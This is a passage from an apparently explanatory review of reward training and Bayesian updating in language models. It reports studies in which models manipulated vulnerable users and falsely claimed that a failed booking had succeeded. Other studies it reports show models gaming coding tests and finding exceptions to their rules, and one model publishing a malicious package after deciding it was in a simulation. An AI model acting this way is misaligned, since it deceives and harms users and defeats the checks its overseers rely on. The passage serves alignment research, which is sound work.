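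Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the conversations that simulated users rated best and worst. Some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model learned to encourage such users to smoke or take drugs. It also learned to tell users it had booked a restaurant when the booking tool had failed, a failure they couldn't see. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with the others.

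Adding safety examples throughout training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A test is unlikely to reveal a strategy used only on gameable users unless it resembles a conversation with one.

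Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings adapted from this work. Half the users in each setting were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully a model treated them than the other users. Larger models exploited gameable users less when playing a therapist, but more when giving general advice or discussing politics.

The therapist's prompt describes the user's character, but in the other settings the model has to infer it from how the user writes. Larger models may be better at noticing subtle cues, which would help them use a conditional strategy. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal partly to these cues and partly to the role the model played. In the therapy setting, safe answers could also earn high rewards from gameable users, so models didn't have to exploit those users to score well.

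### Deleting bad examples and replacing them

A developer who finds bad examples in the training data can delete them or replace them with good ones. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares the two. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and 6,849 ordinary conversations, then asked it 56 questions, mostly not about medicine. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs, when he changed some of the medical examples before training.

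| Change to the bad examples | A quarter of them | Half of them |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Delete them | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| Replace them with correct answers | 19.5% | 14.1% |

Deleting some of the bad medical answers leaves only bad ones, so the data contain no evidence against giving bad medical advice. Replacing some with good answers adds that evidence in the same setting as the bad examples. A further experiment by Epifano supports this explanation. It left all the bad examples in place and added good answers to questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The share of misaligned answers fell to 22.7%, but the model's medical advice hardly improved. Replacing a quarter of the bad medical answers improved medical advice by 17 points on a 100-point scale.

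Correct answers to other medical questions also help. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and replacement. The new answers worked even better when he used them to repair a model that was already misaligned. Training that model for another 107 short steps on corrected answers to the original questions lowered the rate from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same amount of training lowered it to 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions and to 14.9% with ordinary conversations. A developer who knows the subject of the bad examples may therefore not need to find every one.

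These results don't show that the repaired models are safe in every setting. Epifano didn't test whether prompts resembling the training data would bring the misalignment back, as they did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, and he says this possibility affects all his results. The model's medical advice was also still about 10 points worse after the repair than before it was trained on any bad examples.

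### Good character before bad rewards

Developers also try to prevent misbehaviour by teaching a model general principles before it encounters any faulty rewards. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether such principles survive later training that rewards breaking them. They trained gpt-oss-20b on a short "constitution" with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two, to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America, made it easy to measure how well the model had learned the rules. The training used invented documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which another model rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

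The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only when they had rewritten the request as a maths problem. In a copy of gpt-oss-20b without the character training, the share of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the copy. Rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise, but the share still reached 65%. Models trained on the constitution without its rule against harm were slowed about as much, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

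The two kinds of model differed more in their written reasoning. An argument that the model's rules didn't apply came before 92% of harmful answers from the character-trained models and 34% of those from the other kind. One character-trained model described a makeshift knife as "just a small weapon". The character training had apparently left the rules in place, and the later reward taught the models to find exceptions to them.

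In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on coding tasks where cheating earned reward, then tested them on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The ordinary model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. The researchers then devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions in ordinary chat, some of them about not gaming a measure of success, and rewarded answers that followed the constitution. The chat training didn't reduce cheating on the coding tasks.

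Character training still reduced cheating outside coding. On short writing tasks that described an exploitable grading method, such as counting the grateful phrases in a thank-you note, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the ordinary one, even after they had learned to cheat at coding. Both the character training and the coding training therefore had their strongest effects in settings like the ones where they took place. The study used one model and one character-training run for each version of the constitution. Every coding task rewarded cheating, which is harsher than ordinary training, and correction during the coding tasks might have worked better than correction in chat.

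### Split personas or one learner pleasing each grader

*RL creates split personas*, a 2026 post, proposes a general explanation. Post-training first gives a language model a helpful character, or *persona*. If some later training tasks reward cheating, the model shifts towards cheating both in general and specifically in tasks of that kind. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general shift but leaves part of the specific one. The model ends up with different personas for different settings, and each includes beliefs as well as habits.

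The post's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on the real internet during a security test. In its written reasoning, the model noted that this would be wrong outside a simulation. It then concluded that it was in one, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that certified its connections, though they were genuine. The post suggests that training could produce this behaviour if hacking earned reward and the conclusion "this is real, so I should stop" never did. The same model might still judge correctly whether an environment is real when someone asks it.

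The rival view is that a single learner tries to please whoever is grading it, and behaves differently in different settings because the graders differ. The main evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues, who found that o3 increasingly followed what it believed the grader wanted as training went on. The split-persona account doesn't explain this well. The post's guess, held with about 30% confidence, is that "the grader would want this" is a convenient excuse for almost any rewarded behaviour. In a reply to the post, a researcher on the o3 study points out that reasoning about the grader also seems to raise reward when no misbehaviour is involved, but accepts that pleasing the grader doesn't explain all bad behaviour.

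Planted triggers fit the split-persona account better. If training rewarded one-word answers whenever a prompt contained the word "banana", a model would probably learn the habit without forming any belief about a grader who prefers short answers to those prompts. Similarly, Dubiński and colleagues used a Python template to bring out misaligned answers, and nothing in the template suggests that a grader would approve of them.

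The two accounts make different predictions about correction. If a coding assistant cheats because it believes the grader rewards passing the tests by any means, convincing it that the grader reads the code should stop the cheating. If it cheats because coding tasks bring out a persona that cheats, a new belief about the grader may have little effect, and the correction has to take place in coding tasks. Khursheed and colleagues found that reminding their models of the constitution, in the instructions or at the start of the models' reasoning, didn't bring harmful answers back to their earlier level. This result fits a learned habit, but it doesn't decide between the accounts, because the reminders changed the rules the models saw and not their beliefs about the grader.

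Another reply to the post suggests training a model to behave as it predicts it would. Models that misbehave tend to predict that they will behave well, so a model's answer to a question in chat could set the standard for its behaviour in an agentic task. However, the reply notes that some of the relevant behaviour, such as deciding that the internet is simulated, appears only in the model's written reasoning, and that training on that reasoning could teach the model to hide it.

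## Whether updating on reward is Bayesian updating

In the example of the reviewed project, correction changed the assistant's weights on strategies as evidence does under Bayes' rule. If reward always worked like that, a designer could treat the untrained model as a prior and each reward as an observation, and Bayesian statistics would explain when an unintended strategy persists. The comparison holds exactly for the exponential-weights update and for the end point of one common kind of training, but not for the softmax policy gradient. Even where the formulas agree, it isn't obvious what the reward is evidence of.

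### One formula for belief, selection and reward

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by its likelihood L(s) and rescales. The exponential-weights update multiplies the probability of each strategy by exp(η r(s)) and rescales. The two calculations are the same if

L(s) = exp(η r(s)), or equivalently r(s) = ln L(s) / η,

so reward plays the part of the logarithm of a likelihood. When honest solutions earned 0.5, stored answers earned 1 and the step size was 1, the factors were 1.65 for I and 2.72 for U. No probability exceeds 1, but rescaling removes any common factor. Dividing both numbers by 2.72 gives 0.61 and 1, and a Bayesian with those likelihoods would also move p(U) from 0.2 to 0.29.

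Biologists use the same formula for natural selection. The *replicator equation* describes a population of several types, where x(s) is the share of type s, f(s) is its fitness (the average number of descendants) and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. In the next generation,

x′(s) = x(s) · f(s) / f̄.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, pointed out that Bayes' rule has the form of the replicator equation, with hypotheses as the types and likelihood as fitness. Harper (2009) independently described the same correspondence in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*. The prior corresponds to the present population, the posterior to the next generation, and the overall probability of the evidence to the average fitness.

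In continuous time the equation becomes

dx(s)/dt = x(s) · (r(s) − r̄),

with reward as the growth rate. If the rewards stay constant, each share at time t is proportional to its starting value times exp(t · r(s)), which is an exponential-weights update with step size t. Suppose that I starts at 0.1% and earns 1.0, while U earns 0.8. The odds of I against U start at 1 to 999 and grow by a factor of exp(0.2t), so they are even when t is ln(999)/0.2, or about 35 time units. The softmax policy gradient needs about 2,530 units for the same change.

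Because of this correspondence, results about belief can also apply to behaviour. Berk proved a result about learners whose hypotheses are all false, and Shalizi extended it to data with complicated dependencies. Shalizi notes that nearly all his main results would also hold for multiplicative updates with another measure of loss, provided the average loss settles down. An exponential-weights learner therefore concentrates on whichever strategy the grader rewards most, as reliably as Berk's learner concentrates on the least wrong hypothesis.

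The reward-inaction rule also follows the replicator equation, but only on average. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that α is a step size. After using strategy s and receiving reward r, the learner raises p(s) by α · r · (1 − p(s)) and shrinks every other probability by the fraction αr. The average change in p(s) has two parts:

- With probability p(s), the learner uses s and gains α · r(s) · (1 − p(s)).
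- With probability p(k), it uses another strategy k, and p(s) falls by α · r(k) · p(s).

Adding these up gives α · p(s) · (r(s) − r̄), the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997), Börgers and Sarin proved that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit.

A single learner with steps of ordinary size can behave very differently from this average, as in the earlier example where it had a 0.289 probability of never trying I. With α = 0.01 and I again starting at 0.1%, the equation predicts that I will reach one half after about 3,450 attempts. But each use of U shrinks the probability of I by 0.8%, so the learner has about an 88% chance of never trying I. The equation is a good guide to a single learner only if the learner's steps are small compared with the probability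 of the rarest strategy that matters.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers who train language models on reward often add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the model they started with. If p₀ is the starting distribution over strategies, the learner maximises

average reward − β · KL(p, p₀), where KL(p, p₀) = Σ p(s) · ln [p(s) / p₀(s)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measured the fit of hypotheses earlier, and β sets the price of each unit of change. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible distribution is

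p*(s) = p₀(s) · exp(r(s)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is a substitution. The formula for p* implies that r(s) = β · ln [p*(s)/p₀(s)] + β · ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

β · ln Z − β · KL(p, p*).

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise. Perfect training with a KL penalty therefore produces a Bayesian posterior, in which the starting model is the prior and exp(r/β) stands in for the likelihood.

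This posterior can leave nearly all the weight on a worse strategy. If U starts at 99.9% and pays 0.8, and I starts at 0.1% and pays 1.0, the optimum depends on β as follows:

| β | Share of I at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.029 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 96% |

At β = 0.1, U persists even if the grader prefers I, the assistant has tried I thousands of times and the optimiser has worked perfectly. Moving all the weight to I would produce a KL divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The resulting penalty would be 0.69, while the reward would rise by only 0.2.

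Running exponential weights for t time units gives exactly the optimum for β = 1/t, so the penalty has the same effect as stopping early. This is why the two strategies become equally likely at β = 0.029 under the penalty and after 35 time units under exponential weights. The penalty favours whatever was common at the start, so it also protects good behaviour. If honest work starts at 99.9% and earns a reward of 0.8, and gaming the tests earns 1.0, the optimum at β = 0.1 leaves gaming at 0.7%.

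Korbak and colleagues say that the Bayesian view separates two ways training can fail. The designer may have set a bad target, or the training may not reach the target. If the coding assistant uses I 0.7% of the time after training at β = 0.1, it has reached its target, and only a change to the target will help. If it uses I the same 0.7% of the time after training at β = 0.02, the target was 96%, and the assistant probably needs more exploration or more training.

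Changing the prior is one way to change the target. If I starts at 5% instead of 0.1%, its share at β = 0.1 rises from 0.7% to 28%. Relatedly, Korbak (2024) reports in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that using human feedback from the start of a language model's training tends to be more effective than using it only when fine-tuning the finished model.

### Testing the update rules

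Sharing a formula with Bayes' rule is weak evidence that a process is inference. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) stresses Shalizi's wording, that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation and not the reverse. Any process of proportional growth with rescaling has the same form. Harper explains that Bayes' rule is only a special case of the replicator equation, because the fitness of a type may depend on the whole population, while the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how much weight the other hypotheses have.

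The softmax policy gradient falls outside the special case because its fitness depends on the learner's current weights. Its scores change at the rate p(s) · (r(s) − r̄), so it follows the replicator equation with that rate as the fitness. With two strategies, the log odds change 2p(1 − p) times as fast as under exponential weights, as found earlier, where p is the better strategy's current probability. When p is 0.1%, they change about 500 times more slowly. A Bayesian who updated this way would give the same observation much less weight if it supported an unlikely hypothesis.

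Under Bayes' rule and exponential weights, two equally good options keep their ratio, while the softmax gradient widened a ratio of 3 to 1 to about 39 to 1 in the earlier example. In a GRPO experiment reported in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), three answers were equally correct, but the learner collapsed to a single answer. This happened even when it began with almost equal probabilities, because random sampling put one answer ahead. The learner still answered correctly nearly all the time, so the collapse did not show in its score. It could not recover an answer once the expected number of examples of that answer in each group of attempts fell far below one.

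Bayes' rule also gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Suppose an assistant uses I and U equally often, then gets one task that only I passes and one that only U passes. The exponential-weights update ends with I at 50% whichever task comes first. With a step size of 4, the softmax gradient ends with I at 76% if the task that favours I comes first, and at 24% if it comes second. The first task makes one strategy more common, and the softmax gradient then makes a smaller update on the task that favours the other. Smaller step sizes reduce the effect. At a step size of 1, the two results are 50.7% and 49.3%.

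A Bayesian can also handle data that depend on its own choices. If the assistant tries only U, its belief about I changes only to the extent that its hypotheses link I to U. The exponential-weights update needs a reward for every strategy, so a learner that samples which strategy to try has to estimate the rewards for the strategies it didn't try.

A Bayesian's weights also represent degrees of belief, and each likelihood is the probability of a possible observation. The table compares the three rules.

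| Property | Bayes' rule | Exponential weights | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good options keep their ratio | Yes | Yes | No, the leader pulls further ahead |
| The order of feedback makes no difference | Yes | Yes, if the rewards don't depend on the learner's behaviour | No |
| The learner can update correctly on data from its own choices | Yes | Only if it can estimate the rewards of untried strategies | Only on average over many samples |
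| The weights track uncertainty | Yes | No | No |
| Each factor is a probability | Yes | For some rewards | No, it depends on the current weights |

Like the rule in the exponential-weights column, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the ratio of tied strategies and doesn't depend on the order of training, provided training reaches it. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, a failure they call distribution collapse.

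Suppose a designer forces a learner to explore by moving 1% of the weight on each of its two strategies to the other after every update, so that neither can disappear. Biologists would call this mutation, and *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* cites a proof that the replicator equation with mutation is not a Bayesian update. The mutation step corresponds to the way a Bayesian predicts a hidden state that changes over time. A learner with forced exploration therefore resembles a Bayesian who suspects that the best strategy may change, and it keeps testing both strategies even if the best one stays the same.

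### What reward is evidence of

To be a likelihood, exp(r) must be the probability of some event. Korbak and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never positive and define exp(r) as the probability that a text is "optimal". In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best distribution is then exactly the original model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

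The coding assistant could work in the same way. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability of passing, and I always passes while U passes 80% of the time, each update multiplies the odds of I by 1/0.8, or 1.25. This is the Bayesian update on which strategy produced a program, given that the program passed. A designer could get the same result without reward by keeping only the programs that pass and training the assistant to imitate them. If the imitation were perfect, I would go from 0.1% to 50% in 31 rounds.

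The table for different values of β used the pass rates themselves as rewards, not their logarithms. At β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the odds of I by 7.4, about as much as nine rounds of keeping only the passes. The designer set that factor by choosing β, and nothing observed about the programs justifies it. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) argues more generally that an update based on a loss keeps its probabilistic meaning only if the weight on the loss is calibrated against the prior.

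Evidence about how a program came about is also different from evidence about what the designer wants. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the designer wants real solutions, and knows that stored answers will pass the tests whatever the designer wants. It submits stored answers and they pass. A Bayesian's belief about the designer stays at 90%, because the pass was equally probable whether or not the designer wants real solutions. Given the same data, a learner that updates its strategy on reward uses stored answers more often after every such pass.

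### Updating beliefs by a loss

One reply is that updating doesn't need a likelihood. Bissiri and colleagues argue in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) that a person can validly update beliefs with a loss function, which scores how badly each option does on the data. The update multiplies each option's weight by exp(−w · loss), where w is a positive number, and the result is called a *Gibbs posterior*. The update is Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w = 1, and it is the exponential-weights update when the loss is minus the reward.

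On this view, the learner's weights express a belief about which strategy has the highest average reward. This belief is coherent and doesn't require inventing an event called "optimal". But it is about reward rather than the designer's intentions, so a leaky test suite still leads the learner to U. *A Robust Bayesian Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood Method* (2018) also reports that the argument requires the data to be independent of the prior. On-policy data break this condition, because the learner's current weights determine which strategies it tries and are also the prior for its next update.

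*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) proves that a loss-based update is ordinary Bayesian updating if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from a scale and a term that depends only on the data. For a learner trained by reward, this means that the sum of exp(reward) over all possible results must be the same for every strategy.

Suppose the designer runs both strategies on every task, a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0 and the step size is 1. Each task then has four possible results. The update multiplies I's weight by 2.72 in the two where I passes and by 1 in the other two, and these four factors add up to 7.4. U's factors have the same total, so the exponential-weights update is exact Bayesian updating between two hypotheses. One hypothesis is that I passes 73% of the time and U half the time, and the other is the reverse. Both are probably false, but the learner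 still ends up favouring whichever strategy passes more often.

If the assistant runs only U, U's factor is 2.72 for a pass and 1 for a fail, while I's is 1 either way. No pair of hypotheses fits these factors, because the probabilities of a pass and a fail must have the same total under each hypothesis, and these factors total 3.7 for U and 2 for I. If U passes 10 times in 100 attempts, the update multiplies the odds of U by about 22,000, because passes count for U and fails don't count against it. From the same results, a Bayesian with the two hypotheses above would put the odds that I is the better strategy at about 10²² to 1. Subtracting a baseline or dividing each reward by the probability of the attempt can make the average update correct, but individual runs may still lock in to one strategy, as Chung and colleagues showed.

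### Uncertainty that the reward formula leaves out

A larger research programme, often called "RL as inference" and reviewed in Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), treats whole sequences of actions in this way. The learner maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, which amounts to a KL penalty for moving away from choosing at random. Levine explains that this is exact Bayesian inference when actions have predictable effects. When the effects are partly random, it is variational inference, which looks for the closest approximation to the posterior.

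O'Donoghue and colleagues (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the framework ignores *epistemic uncertainty*, uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and that more data could remove. Algorithms built on the framework can therefore do badly even on simple tasks. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the stronger criticism that the framework can produce "invalid and arbitrarily poor posteriors".

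Suppose an assistant knows that U earns 0.5 a round and thinks I earns either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. One round of I would show which. The expected rewards per round are equal, so an update that uses expected reward gives no reason to prefer I. A Bayesian with a discount factor of 0.9, valuing a trial as before, would put trying I at 6.8 and staying with U at 5, so it would try I at once.

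O'Donoghue and colleagues also propose a fix, *K-learning*, which includes estimates of uncertainty. It averages exp(r/β) over the learner's beliefs about the reward instead of taking the exponential of the average reward. With β = 0.1, the factor for I is then the average of exp(9) and exp(1), about 4,050, and the factor for U is exp(5), about 150. An assistant that started with equal weights would use I 96% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the method on small problems and left open how to scale it up. *EUBRL* (2025) proposes another fix, a reward for learning that is weighted most heavily when the learner is most uncertain.

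This objection is weaker when anything the learner might do can already be scored. In Korbak and colleagues' case, the model writes one text and a reward model can score any text, so exploration only requires finding good texts. But a reward model can be wrong about unfamiliar texts, as one was about the formulaic replies of Baldo and colleagues' counsellor. The posterior formula takes such a score as correct and raises the reply's probability accordingly.

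### A KL penalty towards a Bayesian imitator

The remaining objection applies even when training reaches the right posterior. Developers use the KL penalty partly as a safety measure, reasoning that a model that stays close to human-like behaviour won't do anything terrible. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that this safeguard can fail when the starting model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do.

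Suppose an imitator is trained on 1,000 honest programs from a programmer who would never store an answer. Those programs can't establish that the programmer never would. If the imitator began by treating every rate of storing answers as equally probable, it would give the next program a 1 in 1,002 chance of storing answers. A learner that stores answers in that program has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the programmer. After a million honest programs, the divergence from the imitator has only doubled, to 13.8 nats.

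The theorem in the paper is about whole lifetimes of behaviour. It considers an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about the person, and less weight to hypotheses that take a longer program to describe. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened but is simple to describe.
2. For each hypothesis about the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of reward.
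3. The second hypothesis needs a slightly longer program, so its prior weight is smaller by a fixed factor. Twenty extra bits make it about a million times smaller.
4. Until the event happens, both hypotheses predict the data equally well, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their weights.
5. After the event, a learner can therefore switch to pursuing reward for a limited, one-off KL cost, however long it then continues.

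Step 4 uses the same tie that protected the belief in hell in Leike and Hutter's example. The new hypothesis is a conditional strategy, "behave like the person until something new happens". More data from the person help very little, because they only make the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complicated. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

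In the earlier calculation, gaming the tests started at a probability of 0.1%, earned 0.2 more reward per task and rose only to 0.7% when β was 0.1, because the penalty applied to a fresh choice on every task. If one choice settles the assistant's behaviour for ten tasks, gaming earns 2.0 more reward while the penalty is still 0.69, and the optimum favours gaming by almost half a million to one. The two strategies become equally likely at between three and four tasks.

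Cohen and colleagues tested a version of this with Mixtral, an open language model. The trained agent played a teacher chatting with a student, played by another copy of Mixtral. A program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 units per episode. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which gave the agent a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its KL limit on the first few silences, after which the original model would itself have continued the pattern. With a limit of 10, the agent adopted silence less completely.

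A KL allowance of 10 nats lets a learner always do something that the original model would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one of 22,000 real teaching conversations. The original model had probably overestimated how often this happens, and training on reward then reinforced the behaviour. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the agents that had 20 nats. Those agents fell silent more often in longer conversations, although the same allowance had to cover more text. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should count the total KL over a whole episode, not the KL per token.

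Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian, and silence was simple for reasons other than the reward it earned. The theorem is about an imitator that nobody could build. Still, the theoretical result poses a difficulty for the Bayesian view of training, because the failure comes from careful, open-minded prediction, which is what a good Bayesian prior provides.

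Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It takes the hypotheses with a substantial share of the posterior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, a learner that stays within a KL limit of this imitator also stays within that limit of the real person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a language model, and they accept that the limit could also prevent useful behaviour that no human would have thought of.

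### Verdicts for different learners

Updating on reward has the same form as Bayesian updating when the learner uses exponential weights and sees the reward of every strategy. The learner's weights can then be interpreted as beliefs about which strategy scores highest.

Training with a KL penalty gives a posterior if it reaches its optimum. The designer sets how strongly the evidence counts by choosing β, so the posterior doesn't show how confident to be that the favoured strategy is right. If training stops early, the Bayesian formula describes the optimum that training was aiming for, which the learner hasn't reached.

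The reward-inaction rule and the sampled natural gradient match Bayesian updating only on average, and only with small steps. An individual learner can become certain of a strategy after a few lucky attempts, which no Bayesian with reasonable hypotheses would do.

The softmax policy gradient isn't Bayesian even with exact rewards. It fails the tests for ties and for order, and it underweights evidence for rare strategies. In the example, a designer who predicted its behaviour with Bayes' rule would expect a rare intended strategy to win about 70 times sooner than it does.

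An agent that receives rewards as observations and updates explicit beliefs about its environment, such as AIXI, is Bayesian by construction. The small networks in Mikulik and colleagues' study were nearly Bayesian when they adapted within an episode with their weights fixed. The policy gradient that trained them was not Bayesian, so a system can use its memory in a Bayesian way even if training does not update its weights that way.

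Large networks trained on reward don't fit any of these cases neatly. Their update rules are closest to the sampled policy gradients, usually with some limit on how far the model moves, but their strategies share parameters, so no strategy has its own weight for a rule to multiply. Neither the equivalence results nor the failures of the softmax gradient on a short list of strategies therefore establish whether such a network is a Bayesian learner.

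## Whether trained networks resemble samples from a Bayesian posterior

Random settings of a network's parameters define a prior over strategies, even though the network has no separate weight for each one. A strategy's prior probability is the share of random settings that produce it, and its posterior probability is its share of the settings that pass the graded cases. If three times as many settings make the coding assistant use strategy U as strategy I, and both strategies pass the tests, U is three times as probable as I under the posterior.

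One could train a network by drawing random settings until one passes, a method called *guess and check*, but this would take far too long for any useful network. Real networks learn by *gradient descent*, which starts from one random setting and changes it in small steps that reduce the error. *Stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. If SGD arrived at each strategy about as often as guess and check does, Bayesian statistics would describe trained networks even though no training step applies Bayes' rule.

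### Comparing training with guessing

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether trained networks resemble samples from a Bayesian posterior on small tasks. In one task, they trained a network to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 images of handwriting and recorded how it labelled 100 other images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, and a large network can fit the training images and still produce any of them. The researchers trained the network a million times from new random settings and counted how often each labelling came up. They estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when their layers are infinitely wide.

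The two methods mostly found the same labellings. The 913 found by both accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior. SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the posterior 1.61%. Results were similar for other kinds of network, images of clothing and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up a much larger share of the parameter settings, and that SGD makes only smaller differences.

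The evidence has limits. Every task had two classes, the test sets had 50 to 100 items, and the posterior was an approximation. The networks also learned from fixed examples with correct answers, so their choices didn't affect their training data.

Later researchers argued over a closely related idea, the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that, among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume in parameter space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls its own strongest version of the hypothesis unrealistic. Experimental results also conflicted. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that guess and check did worse than SGD, while Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 that typical networks with a low training error often did as well as highly tuned SGD.

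Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more. They tested training sets of sizes in between, on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy, which took up to about three weeks per network. The table shows the test accuracy of their basic network on ten kinds of handwritten digit.

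| Training examples | Typical random setting that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap shrank at each step in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. This reconciles the earlier results fairly well, but a gap of 13.5 points is still large, and 600 examples are not enough to tell whether it would close.

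The answer also depends on the network's width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network that multiplies several weight matrices together. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than weights chosen at random without looking at the data. It gets better as the number of matrices grows. Gradient descent did well throughout. The theorem about width requires a different kind of activation function from the one Mingard and colleagues used, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they do rule out a general claim that training and guessing are interchangeable.

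### How the posterior weighs loss against complexity

Even as an idealisation, a posterior over parameters can do something that a posterior over a short list of strategies cannot: favour a worse strategy because it is simpler, then switch to a better one as data accumulate. *Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes when this happens in models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

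The theory measures complexity by how precisely the parameters have to be set. If a network has one parameter w and a loss of w², the best setting is 0, and settings with a loss below some limit ε lie between −√ε and √ε. The width of that range is proportional to ε to the power 1/2, so making the limit 100 times stricter makes the range 10 times narrower. The exponent is the *learning coefficient*, λ, which is 1/2 here. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the same change makes the region 100 times smaller, and λ is 1. With one parameter and a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near 0, λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, so a network with a billion parameters can still have a small λ.

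The posterior's formula then takes three steps:

1. After n observations, the posterior multiplies the weight of each setting by exp(−n · loss).
2. Near a good setting with loss L, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of L keep much of their weight. The size of that region is proportional to (1/n)^λ.
3. The total weight of the region is therefore roughly exp(−nL) · n^(−λ).

Taking minus the logarithm gives the region's *free energy*,

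F = nL + λ log n,

and the posterior favours the region with the lowest F. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior.

Suppose a simple policy has a loss of 0.1 and λ = 2, and a perfect policy has a loss of 0 and λ = 10. The simple policy's free energy is then 0.1n + 2 log n, and the perfect policy's is 10 log n.

| Observations, n | F of the simple policy | F of the perfect policy | What the posterior favours |
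|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 46.1 | simple, overwhelmingly |
| 400 | 52.0 | 59.9 | simple, by about 2,800 to 1 |
| 497 | 62.1 | 62.1 | neither |
| 600 | 72.8 | 64.0 | perfect, by about 6,800 to 1 |

The switch comes when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 8/0.1 = 80, which gives n ≈ 497. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. A designer who stopped at 400 observations would almost always get the simple policy, even though the learning had worked correctly.

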